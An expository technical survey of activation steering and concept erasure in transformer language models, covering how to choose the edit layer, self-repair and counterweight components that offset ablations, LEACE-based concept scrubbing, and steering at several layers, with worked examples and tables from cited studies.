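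One possible reason late edits are less efficient is that the output head responds strongly to only a few directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with a one-token answer, the part of the stream most closely tied to the predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands, and it was no larger in wider models. A vector added near the output has to change this small part to affect the next token, whereas one added earlier can lie outside it because later blocks can convert the vector into a change there.

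The rest of the stream still affects what the model writes later. When Guda disturbed the high-variance directions closest to the prediction, the text changed immediately, but disturbing the next group of directions changed it only some tokens later. A test that checks only the next token could therefore miss part of an edit's effect.

### Depth when the aim is removal

An edit that removes a concept can come too early as well as too late. With the prompt "The city with the Eiffel Tower is", the stream in the first layers contains the words, but the network may not yet have computed that the city is Paris. Projecting out a direction for Paris at that point removes very little. Although the edit is at a cut, information about the words still passes through, and later blocks can compute the answer from it.

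If the edit comes after the network has worked out the city, other blocks may already have used the result. In the job application example, this left the unfair score in place after the researcher had removed gender. The useful range lies between these points. A probe at each layer can show where the concept first becomes readable, and activation patching can show up to which layer replacing it still changes the answer. Neither is enough alone, since information can stay readable long after the model has stopped using it, as the experiments on image tokens showed.

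Linear erasure adds a reason to edit later. It can leave a nonlinear trace of the concept, and each MLP after the edit gives the network another chance to decode that trace and write the concept back in a linearly readable form. After the last block, only the output head can use what remains. A researcher who relies on linear erasure must therefore weigh the harm already done in earlier blocks against the risk that later blocks might recover the concept.

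### Trying every layer

The most direct way to choose a layer is a sweep. The researcher computes a steering vector for each layer, adds it there at several strengths, runs the model on test prompts and keeps the layer with the best result. With 32 layers, 5 strengths and 100 prompts, this takes 16,000 runs. The activations before the edited layer don't change, so the researcher can save computation by computing them once for each prompt and reusing them.

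A fair sweep across layers scales the edit to the stream's length at each layer. An edit of 10% of that length would be 7.5 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and 18.8 at layer 24. Using the same absolute length everywhere would favour layers where the stream is short, and an edit at a late layer could fail only because it was too small relative to the stream.

The layer with the highest success rate also needs a second test on new prompts. Suppose an edit has a true success rate of 50% at all 32 layers. With 100 prompts, each measured rate would typically be off by about 5 points. If these errors were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 60% by chance.

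Even a careful sweep measures the layer and the vector together. If a vector made by subtracting averages does badly, the layer may be unsuitable, or the averages may not capture the right direction there. Training a vector at each layer, as Sinii and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem. In their Qwen model, every layer from 0 to 22 scored between 35% and 40% with sampling, so the exact layer mattered much less than one might expect. However, this method requires a separate reinforcement learning run for each layer, which few people would do just to choose a site.

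### Finding information is different from finding a good site

It seems natural to edit where the model stores or uses the information. Causal tracing was an early method for locating facts in a model. The researcher adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores the original activations one site at a time. If restoring a site brings back the right answer, that site appears to carry the fact.

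In 2023, Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that these causal tracing results did not predict where to edit. They changed facts by altering the weights of an MLP at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the causal tracing result for that layer. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often worked well at layers that causal tracing had not picked out.

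The residual stream makes this less surprising. If layer 6 writes the answer "Paris" to the stream and a researcher changes layer 10 to write a stronger "Rome", the model answers "Rome", even though layer 10 had no role in storing the original fact. Causal tracing identifies which activations carry information in an ordinary run, while someone editing the model needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. For removal, these locations are more closely related, because a projection can only remove what is present where it is applied.

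Hase and colleagues edited weights, but later work on activations has found similar gaps. Nadaf's vectors steered models well at layers where the output head could not decode them. Khan and colleagues first picked directions that were active more often on relevant prompts than on neutral text, then kept only those that measurably changed the model's output when forced to be active.

The most systematic comparison for steering is by Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*. One of the methods they tested chooses the layer where two classes of examples are easiest to tell apart. Its score compares the variation between the class averages, B, with the variation within the classes, W, both measured along the steering vector:

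D = B / (B + W)

If B and W are both 1, the score is 0.5. If the examples in each class are twice as spread out, W becomes 4 and the score falls to 0.2. This score is appealing because the researcher already has the activations from computing the steering vector and doesn't need to run the model again.

The comparison used questions about six personality traits, such as conscientiousness, and measured the probability that the model gave the answer matching the trait. About 700 pairs of examples supplied the vectors and the scores, and another 100 examples served as the test. With a single edited layer, the average results over the six traits were:

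| Model | No edit | Random layer | Class separation | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
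| Average | 75.3% | 76.6% | 76.5% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Choosing the layer by class separation did no better on average than choosing it at random. LayerNavigator, a 2025 method, adds a second term to the score: the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair. Layers therefore score higher when the pairs' differences point in similar directions, and this improved results by about one point.

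Class separation can also reflect the test format. The answers in these datasets are Yes and No, so the difference between the two activations in a pair includes the difference between those two words. The sign of this word difference depends on which answer matches the trait. If Yes matches the trait in half of the pairs, the word difference cancels in the average, but it can still add to the variation within the classes and so change a layer's score. If Yes matched in 70% of the pairs, 40% of the word difference would remain in the steering vector.

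### TopoSteer

The method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, TopoSteer, measures how widely the pairs differ from one another. For each layer, the researcher

1. rescales every coordinate to have zero mean and equal variance over all the examples,
2. subtracts the activation for the non-matching answer from the activation for the matching one, which gives one point per pair,
3. finds the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points (a minimum spanning tree) and adds up its length.

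The researcher adds the ordinary steering vector at the layer with the longest network. If three pairs are at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the shortest network connecting them has lines of length 3 and 4, so the score is 7. Adding the same vector to all three points changes their average but leaves the score at 7. The score therefore doesn't depend on the average of the points, which is the steering vector before rescaling.

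TopoSteer picks the layers where the individual differences are far apart, and it is hard to see why this should work. Steering replaces all these differences with their average, which should do the least damage where they are close together. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score and class separation rank layers in opposite orders if only the spread within the classes changes. The proof explains why the two methods disagree, but not why more spread should mean better steering, so the case for TopoSteer has to rest on the experiments.

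The experimental results are mixed. The researchers tried one, two and three edited layers on each of the five models and report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of these 15 comparisons, with one tie. Their figures support this count only for a variant that scales every difference to length one before computing the score. The standard version won 7, lost 7 and tied one. The variant's success is also hard to reconcile with the theory's explanation that earlier scores fail because they ignore the lengths of the differences, since the variant ignores them too.

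Most of the variant's advantage with one edited layer comes from Qwen 3B. Without that model, the variant averages 81.1% and LayerNavigator 81.0%. In one test with three edited layers on Qwen 3B, which has 36 layers, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, while the variant chose layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.9%. The better layers were therefore at the very end, where steering had been most difficult in Gemma. The test scored a one-word answer, which may suit late edits better than longer text does.

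TopoSteer takes little compute because it needs no additional runs of the model, only the distance between every two points, which comes to 244,650 distances per layer for 700 pairs. One could use it to shorten a list of candidate layers before a sweep, and little would be lost if its ranking turned out to be wrong.

### A different layer for each input

All these methods use one layer for every prompt, but the layer where an edit has the most effect can differ between prompts. For example, suppose a block computes 3·max(0, h) from a single number h, with no skip connection. If h = 1, adding 2 before the block raises its output from 3 to 9, while adding 2 after the block raises it only to 5. If h = −3, adding 2 before the block leaves the output at 0, because the sum is still negative, while adding 2 after the block raises it to 2.

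In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often this matters in real models. They used 13 sets of two-answer questions about behaviours and personality traits. For a given input and layer, they added the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other. The input's steerability at that layer is the slope of the line through these seven points. A negative slope means steering pushes the model the wrong way.

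The best layer for an individual input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B, which has 40. Using each input's own best layer raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are an upper limit, because they require first trying every layer on each input.

The W2S method instead trains a small network to predict the best layer for each prompt. It first runs the full sweep of layers on 400 training examples for each behaviour and labels each example with its best layer. A separate language model turns each prompt into a vector, and the network learns to predict the layer from that vector. For a new prompt, W2S adds the predicted layer's steering vector at the last token.

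With ordinary averaged steering vectors, W2S raised steerability by 19% in Llama (from 1.26 to 1.50) and by 12% in Qwen (from 1.49 to 1.68), well below the upper limits. The share of inputs that moved in the intended direction rose from 75.4% to 84.6% in Llama, but only from 83.3% to 85.4% in Qwen. W2S kept its advantage when the researchers added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts, although it had not been trained on such prompts.

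Results were more uneven on longer answers. For safety in Llama, W2S raised average steerability from −0.05 to 0.86, but steering moved only 55.9% of inputs in the intended direction. For truthfulness in Qwen, W2S did slightly worse than a fixed layer when Gadgil and colleagues combined it with a method that computes a separate steering vector for each input.

In both Llama and Qwen, computing a vector for each input improved steerability more than choosing a better layer did, and doing both worked best. With the layer still fixed, the per-input vectors raised steerability from 1.26 to 2.10 in Llama, an improvement of 67%, and by 26% in Qwen.

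Gadgil and colleagues argue that W2S takes no more work to prepare than a fixed layer, since choosing a fixed layer also takes a sweep. This is true only if both sweeps use the same number of examples. Labelling 400 examples in a 32-layer model takes about 77,000 runs for each behaviour, and a researcher who wants a single layer could manage with far fewer. Training the small network takes less than a minute. In use, predicting the layer adds at most a second per prompt, and the version in the main experiments uses a commercial OpenAI model to turn prompts into vectors.

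Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a related method that selects several layers for each input. Averaged over one, two and three edited layers, W2S-Multi reached 81.3% and TopoSteer 78.9%. The complete evaluation took 15.9 minutes per model for W2S-Multi and 8.4 for TopoSteer, so W2S-Multi's better result would be worth the extra time for most purposes. The comparison used the standard version of TopoSteer. The unit-length variant averages about 81.5% by the same measure, again because of Qwen 3B. But a researcher would need test results to choose between the two versions, and the reason for using TopoSteer was to avoid such tests.

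## Downstream components that counteract an edit

Even without dilution, an edit that reaches every later block can change the output much less than expected, because some later components respond to the change and offset part of it.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose an attention head writes a vector that raises the logit of the correct next token by 0.5. The skip connections carry this vector straight to the output head, but later blocks also read it and change what they write. The direct effect is the change in the logit through the skip connections alone, with every other component held at its original output. The total effect also includes changes to the logit from later components' responses.

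The direct effect is the head's output multiplied by the correct token's row of W, using the normalization divisor from the original run. The total effect is how far the logit moves when the network runs again without the head's contribution. This removal, called ablation, can set the head's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input.

If nothing downstream responded, ablating this head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network must have added back 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as this gap:

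self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the example, the gap is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is a net figure, because some later components may depend on the head's output, and removing it then lowers the logit further. If this effect lowers the logit by 0.4 and other components raise it by 0.7, the gap is still 0.3. A small gap can therefore result from large, opposing responses.

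### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first known case in 2022, while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Attention heads that they called name movers copy the right name to the last position. When they ablated these heads, other heads (backup name movers) supplied the name. Negative name movers, which normally lower the name's score, also lowered it less. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

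McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. The behaviour therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still strengthen it in GPT-2.

The experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Each run replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token with that layer's output on another prompt, using 15 other prompts in turn, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model preferred. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break whatever depends on the missing layer.

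Ablating the attention in layer 18, for example, made the attention in layer 20 contribute far more to the preferred token's logit, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many of the late MLPs lowered the same logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

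In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were also fairly regular. At layer 23, a linear fit on the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the downstream response. Almost all of that response came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two mechanisms with tiny networks. Each has an input u, a component that outputs x = u, and a later component that adds f to x. For erasure, f = −x. For a backup, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and otherwise f = u. With u = 1, the outputs are:

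| Network | Intact | With x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

In both networks, x has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, so the size of the compensation alone doesn't show whether the later component was opposing x all along or switched on only when x disappeared. To find out, the researcher also has to look at what the later component does in the intact network.

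### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single attention heads. They examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In several model families, ablating many of the later-layer heads triggered self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens the network overcorrected, and the right answer's logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

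One contribution comes from the final normalization. A head with a large direct effect usually writes in a direction that other components also write in, so removing its output shortens the stream. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

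If an edit removes a direct effect of 0.5 from a logit of 15, and the normalization divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalization has restored 0.29 of the lost 0.5 without any neuron or head changing its output.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the type of ablation affected how often the normalization divisor shrank. It shrank on 90.66% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, on 98.75% when it was replaced with the average output, and on all tokens when it was set to zero. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalization at around 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they advise treating the number as a rough indication.

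Neurons that perform erasure also contribute. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of this erasure. In Llama 7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher can't prevent erasure simply by disabling the same few neurons every time.

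Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error remaining in the stream's current estimate of the answer. If the head that normally supplies a name is missing, the stream still contains the signal that a name is needed, and a later head with the same ability can respond to it. In support, they report that backup name movers start copying names when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But some heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may apply only to tasks that several layers can perform.

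### Deleting whole layers

Experiments that delete whole blocks also suggest that language models contain a lot of redundancy. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single blocks or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining, and that models with more layers were more robust. The first block was an exception, because deleting or swapping it left the models almost unable to choose between tokens. In the middle of the network, swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one.

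The models' robustness may arise because skip connections lead training to build many short paths that don't depend strongly on one another, an explanation Veit and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. The GPT-2 models were more robust than the Pythia models, possibly because of dropout or their smaller layers.

Lad and colleagues measured the total effect of removing a block on the model's predictions, which doesn't isolate self-repair. The predictions may change little because later blocks compensate for the loss, because other blocks already supply the same information, or because the block contributed little on most tokens. Separating these explanations would also require measuring the direct effects. In either of the first two cases, removing a block's output to remove a concept may leave the behaviour largely intact.

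### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They claim that later components already oppose the upstream signal in the intact network, and that an ablation merely ends this opposition. They tested this by varying the signal in steps instead of deleting it.

Four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Setting these core neurons to their values on the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers' logits by 53% to 57%.

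Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner. The dose λ is defined by

edited activation = m + λ(a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the other statement. Every ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose, but the researcher usually doesn't know which. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m = 3. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement is a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a full reversal. On the false statement it is a dose of 1.5, which strengthens the signal the researcher wanted to remove.

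Replacing the activation with an average gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair, but the dose can be extreme when the pair's two activations are close together. For one name mover head in GPT-2 small, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had edited the core to the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

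contribution = own + γλ

The number γ is the component's response to the core, and "own" is the part that doesn't change with the dose. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3, and the core itself contributes 5λ. If the two contributions simply add up, the margin changes as follows:

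| Dose λ | Core | Counterweight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −5 | 4 | −1 |

Removing the signal directly subtracts 5 from the margin, but the counterweight's contribution rises from −2 to 1, so the margin falls by only 2. A researcher running an ablation study would report self-repair of 3 and might describe the counterweight as a backup that became active to support the answer, although γ was −3 throughout.

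The experiment covered 81 directions downstream of the core, mostly single MLP neurons. Slopes were reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. In Gemma, one neuron that promotes the word "wrong" lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 when the core was fully reversed.

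Normalization explains little of this. Ahmad and colleagues calculated its contribution for one prominent neuron in each of three of the four models and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. Rushing and Nanda found a much larger share when they deleted components. The two results are compatible because deleting a component shortens the stream, which reversing a signal need not do. Ahmad and colleagues say that deletion experiments still need to control for normalization.

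### How well the law holds up

They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variation at these new doses. This shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear. Connecting the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a curve through the three original points gave about a sixth. Most responses levelled off beyond a full reversal, so the law applies only to doses within the natural range.

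A straight line also doesn't fully rule out components that switch on at a threshold dose, because each point is an average over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If the threshold varied from pair to pair, spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average would still be a straight line. Ruling this out would require fitting each pair separately.

The definition of a counterweight also leaves some room for disagreement. A component with own = 3 and γ = −3 contributes 0 in the intact network and 3 once the signal is gone. The equation fits two descriptions of this component. It could be opposing the core while something else offsets the opposition, or it could be a backup whose contribution grows gradually as the core weakens. The case for opposition is strongest for components such as the Gemma neuron, which measurably worked against the right answer before anyone edited the core.

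Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the original name-copying task in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that lie downstream of the core, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was a head that earlier research had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. Five of the seven backup name movers followed the law, and the other two showed no measurable response.

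The dose could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. When a replacement activation comes from random text, the dose is random, so even a component with a fixed γ would respond by a different amount each time. But Ahmad and colleagues didn't test ordinary text, where it is unclear what the partner of a given passage should be. In the four larger models, they also chose the directions in advance, picking ones whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general, and the main results come from a single task with a one-word answer. There is good evidence that some self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact network, but a single explanation for all self-repair remains a hypothesis.

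### Consequences for the choice of site

Other components are most likely to compensate for an edit when it removes the output of a single component. Those that supply the same information continue to do so, and those that normally oppose the removed signal stop opposing it. In models with two core neurons, editing both changed the later components more than editing either one alone. At low edit strengths, the change was larger than the sum of the two separate effects, because when only one neuron was edited, the other still supplied part of the signal.

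Editing the whole residual stream after these components closes the parallel routes. Later counterweights still change their output because their input has changed, but they can't restore a concept that the edit has removed completely. Suppose the core adds +5 to the difference between the "True" and "False" logits for a true statement and −5 for a false one, while a counterweight adds −3 and +3. Without the edit, the logit differences are +2 and −2. If the researcher removes the signal from the stream between the core and the counterweight, both become 0. The removal has worked, even though the change of 2 is small compared with the core's direct effect of 5.

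The opposition weakens steering. If a researcher adds a signal with a direct effect of 5 before this counterweight, the output changes by only 2. More than doubling α might make up the difference, but the effective steering vectors in the study by Shih and colleagues were already many times as long as a natural change, and the straight-line law can't predict how a counterweight responds to an edit of that size. Ahmad and colleagues tested no doses above 1, so their results don't show what happens when steering strengthens a signal already in the input.

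If the researcher instead adds the signal after the counterweight, the full 5 reaches the output, apart from the effect of normalization. But the strongest counterweights can come very late. The neurons with the largest negative slopes were in the final layer's MLP in Qwen and Mistral, and in layer 38 of 42 in Gemma. Only Llama's was clearly earlier, in layer 23 of 32, and it was much weaker. To avoid the counterweights in Qwen or Mistral, the researcher would have to edit just before the output head and accept the drawbacks of editing there.

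The weights can help a researcher find counterweights before running any edits. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that the core writes with the directions that each later component reads. γ tended to be larger when the match was closer, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The comparison doesn't show the sign of γ, so a researcher still has to edit the core at a few strengths to tell a counterweight from a relay.

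## Editing at several layers at once

Counterweights offset part of an edit. Later blocks can also reverse a removal if any trace of the concept survives. Suppose a researcher projects the direction v out of the stream after block 10, but a copy of the concept remains along another direction w. If block 14 reads w and writes the same value along v, the concept is again available along v to every later block. This can happen even if the surviving copy is nonlinear, because an MLP can decode it and write the result along v.

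An edit that removes every trace of the concept at a cut does not have to be repeated at later layers, but projection and linear erasure rarely remove every trace. To keep the activations free of any component along v, the researcher therefore has to project it out again at every later layer, and preferably before every sublayer, since an MLP can read what attention has just written in the same block. Even then, a block could write the concept along another direction. Keeping the concept linearly unreadable at every layer requires a new erasure map for each one.

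### The LEACE map

The method *LEACE* introduces for this purpose is called concept scrubbing, and it uses the LEACE map at each layer. The condition for linear erasure, equal class means, holds exactly when no coordinate of the activation has any covariance with the class labels. If Σ_hz is the table of these covariances, an edit of the form Ph + b turns it into PΣ_hz, so the erasure is complete exactly when

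PΣ_hz = 0

Many matrices P satisfy this, including the one that sets everything to zero. LEACE uses the one with the smallest average squared change:

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, W does the rescaling described earlier, Q picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, let s be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the formula becomes

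r(h) = h − s · (sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The edit moves h only along s, but how far it moves h depends on all the coordinates. In a two-coordinate example, the second coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to whether a noun is singular or plural. The first coordinate equals the second plus 1 for plural nouns and the second minus 1 for singular nouns, and both kinds of noun are equally common. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so ordinary projection sets it to zero and turns both (3, 2) and (1, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE turns both into (2, 2), because it removes the ±1 and keeps the part of the first coordinate unrelated to grammatical number. Its average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for projection.

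### Concept scrubbing

To scrub a model, the researcher takes a large sample of labelled text and

1. computes the states that enter the first layer,
2. fits a LEACE map to these states and their labels,
3. applies the map to the states,
4. runs the layer on the scrubbed states to get the input of the next layer, and repeats from step 2.

An edit at one layer changes the states at every later layer. *LEACE* therefore warns that fitting all the maps on the unedited model and then switching them on together, though simpler, may not erase the concept completely.

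A small example shows how this can happen. The first coordinate of a state is −1 for class A and +1 for class B. The second is 0 for class A and, equally often, −2 or +2 for class B. The next layer computes

y = |second coordinate| − first coordinate − 1

In the unedited model, y is 0 for both classes, so a map fitted on that model's states leaves y unchanged. Scrubbing sets the first coordinate to 0. That coordinate had been cancelling a signal in the second, so y becomes −1 for class A and +1 for class B. A map fitted on the scrubbed states removes this difference.

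Fitting the edits in order takes more storage or more computation. Saving the states between layers took up to 500 GB in the experiments, and recomputing them instead makes the computation grow with the square of the number of layers.

The experiments removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from seven language models. About 4.2 million tokens were used to fit the maps and another 4.2 million to test them. As a control, the experiments removed the same number of random directions. They also tested SAL, a similar erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

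| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
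| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. The control supports this, since removing random directions did almost no harm. But three of the four scrubbed Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone, which use no context. A model that lacked only grammatical categories should still do better than that, so the edits probably caused other damage too. The control can't rule this out, because random directions usually carry much less of the activations' variance than the directions a concept occupies. The increase in loss also depends on the erasure method, since SAL erases the same linear information as LEACE but raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 2.55 bits, compared with 1.04 for LEACE.

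The maps acted on the normalized copy of the stream that enters each block, so the stream itself kept the information, and the skip connections could carry it to the output head. The results therefore show how well the models predict text when their blocks can't linearly read parts of speech, even though the information remains in the network. The experiments didn't measure how much of the concept each layer wrote back before the next edit.

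Iterative nullspace projection is much harder to repeat across layers. In a separate experiment on BERT, it removed 360 directions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 directions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so iterative projection deleted almost half of them at the edited layer. This damage can accumulate across layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers lost 360 random directions, a vector written at the start would keep on average about 0.05% of its squared length, compared with 76% if each layer lost 17. Real removals overlap from layer to layer, so the true loss would be smaller. *LEACE* states that using the iterative method at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish, although its own test of that method edited one layer at a time.

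### How doses add up

Repeating a projection has no further effect unless a block has written to the cleared direction since the last projection. Repeated additions accumulate. If a researcher adds the same vector of length 2 at five layers, the skip connections carry every copy forward, and the copies sum to a vector of length 10 at the end. The edits also change the later blocks' outputs, which are added to the same sum.

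The total is shorter if the vectors point in different directions. For K vectors of length a whose pairwise cosine similarity averages c, it is

total length = a√(K + K(K − 1)c)

Five vectors of length 2 add up to a vector of length 10 if they are parallel, about 8.5 if the cosine similarity c between each pair is 0.65, and about 4.5 if they are at right angles. Dividing each vector by the number of vectors, K, keeps the total length constant if they are parallel, while dividing by √K keeps it constant if they are at right angles. A comparison between editing one layer and editing five is weak evidence of the value of extra layers unless it also controls the total dose.

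Vectors computed separately at each layer can easily overshoot. Suppose two groups of examples differ by 4 along v at both layer 10 and layer 11, and an edit at layer 10 reaches layer 11 unchanged. Adding 4 at each layer then moves the first group by 8, twice the distance to the second. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes Mean Activation Transport, which avoids this by applying the edit at one layer before computing the vector for the next. In the example, the remaining difference at layer 11 would be 0, so no second edit would be needed. Concept scrubbing uses the same principle.

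A third option is to fit the edits at all layers together. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes LinEAS, which does this by adjusting the edits so that the edited activations match the target activations at each layer. A penalty on the number of edits can switch off those that add little.

### CircuitSteer

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) give another reason to steer at several layers. They argue that later layers can undo the effect of a single edit, and that repeated edits in compatible directions prevent this. Self-repair makes the idea plausible.

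Their method uses sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It links two features at neighbouring autoencoder layers if both are active on the same input and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It then keeps the 30 links that best distinguish text showing the target behaviour from other text. At each layer, the steering vector is the average direction of the features in these links. A cosine similarity of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so linked features can be nearly at right angles, though most pairs of random directions in such large spaces are even less similar.

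The researchers measured how much steering reduced toxic text, anger and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view). They also divided the perplexity of the steered text by that of the unsteered text and accepted ratios from 0.01 to 1.5. A ratio far above 1 suggests incoherent text, and one near 0 suggests repetition. Of the nine methods, only CircuitSteer achieved a usable reduction in all eight combinations of model and dataset, although other methods often did better on individual combinations.

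These results don't establish the proposed mechanism, because Saadatinia and colleagues measured the generated text, not the path of the residual stream. Their control experiments gave mixed results. The table shows the reduction in percentage points, with the perplexity ratio in brackets.

| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
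| Full method | 5.4 (1.04) | 7.5 (1.06) | 12.8 (1.49) | 9.0 (0.12) |
| No alignment requirement | Outside range | 8.8 (0.97) | 9.3 (1.34) | 7.3 (0.11) |
| One layer only | Outside range | 5.7 (0.94) | 19.3 (1.04) | 9.0 (0.12) |

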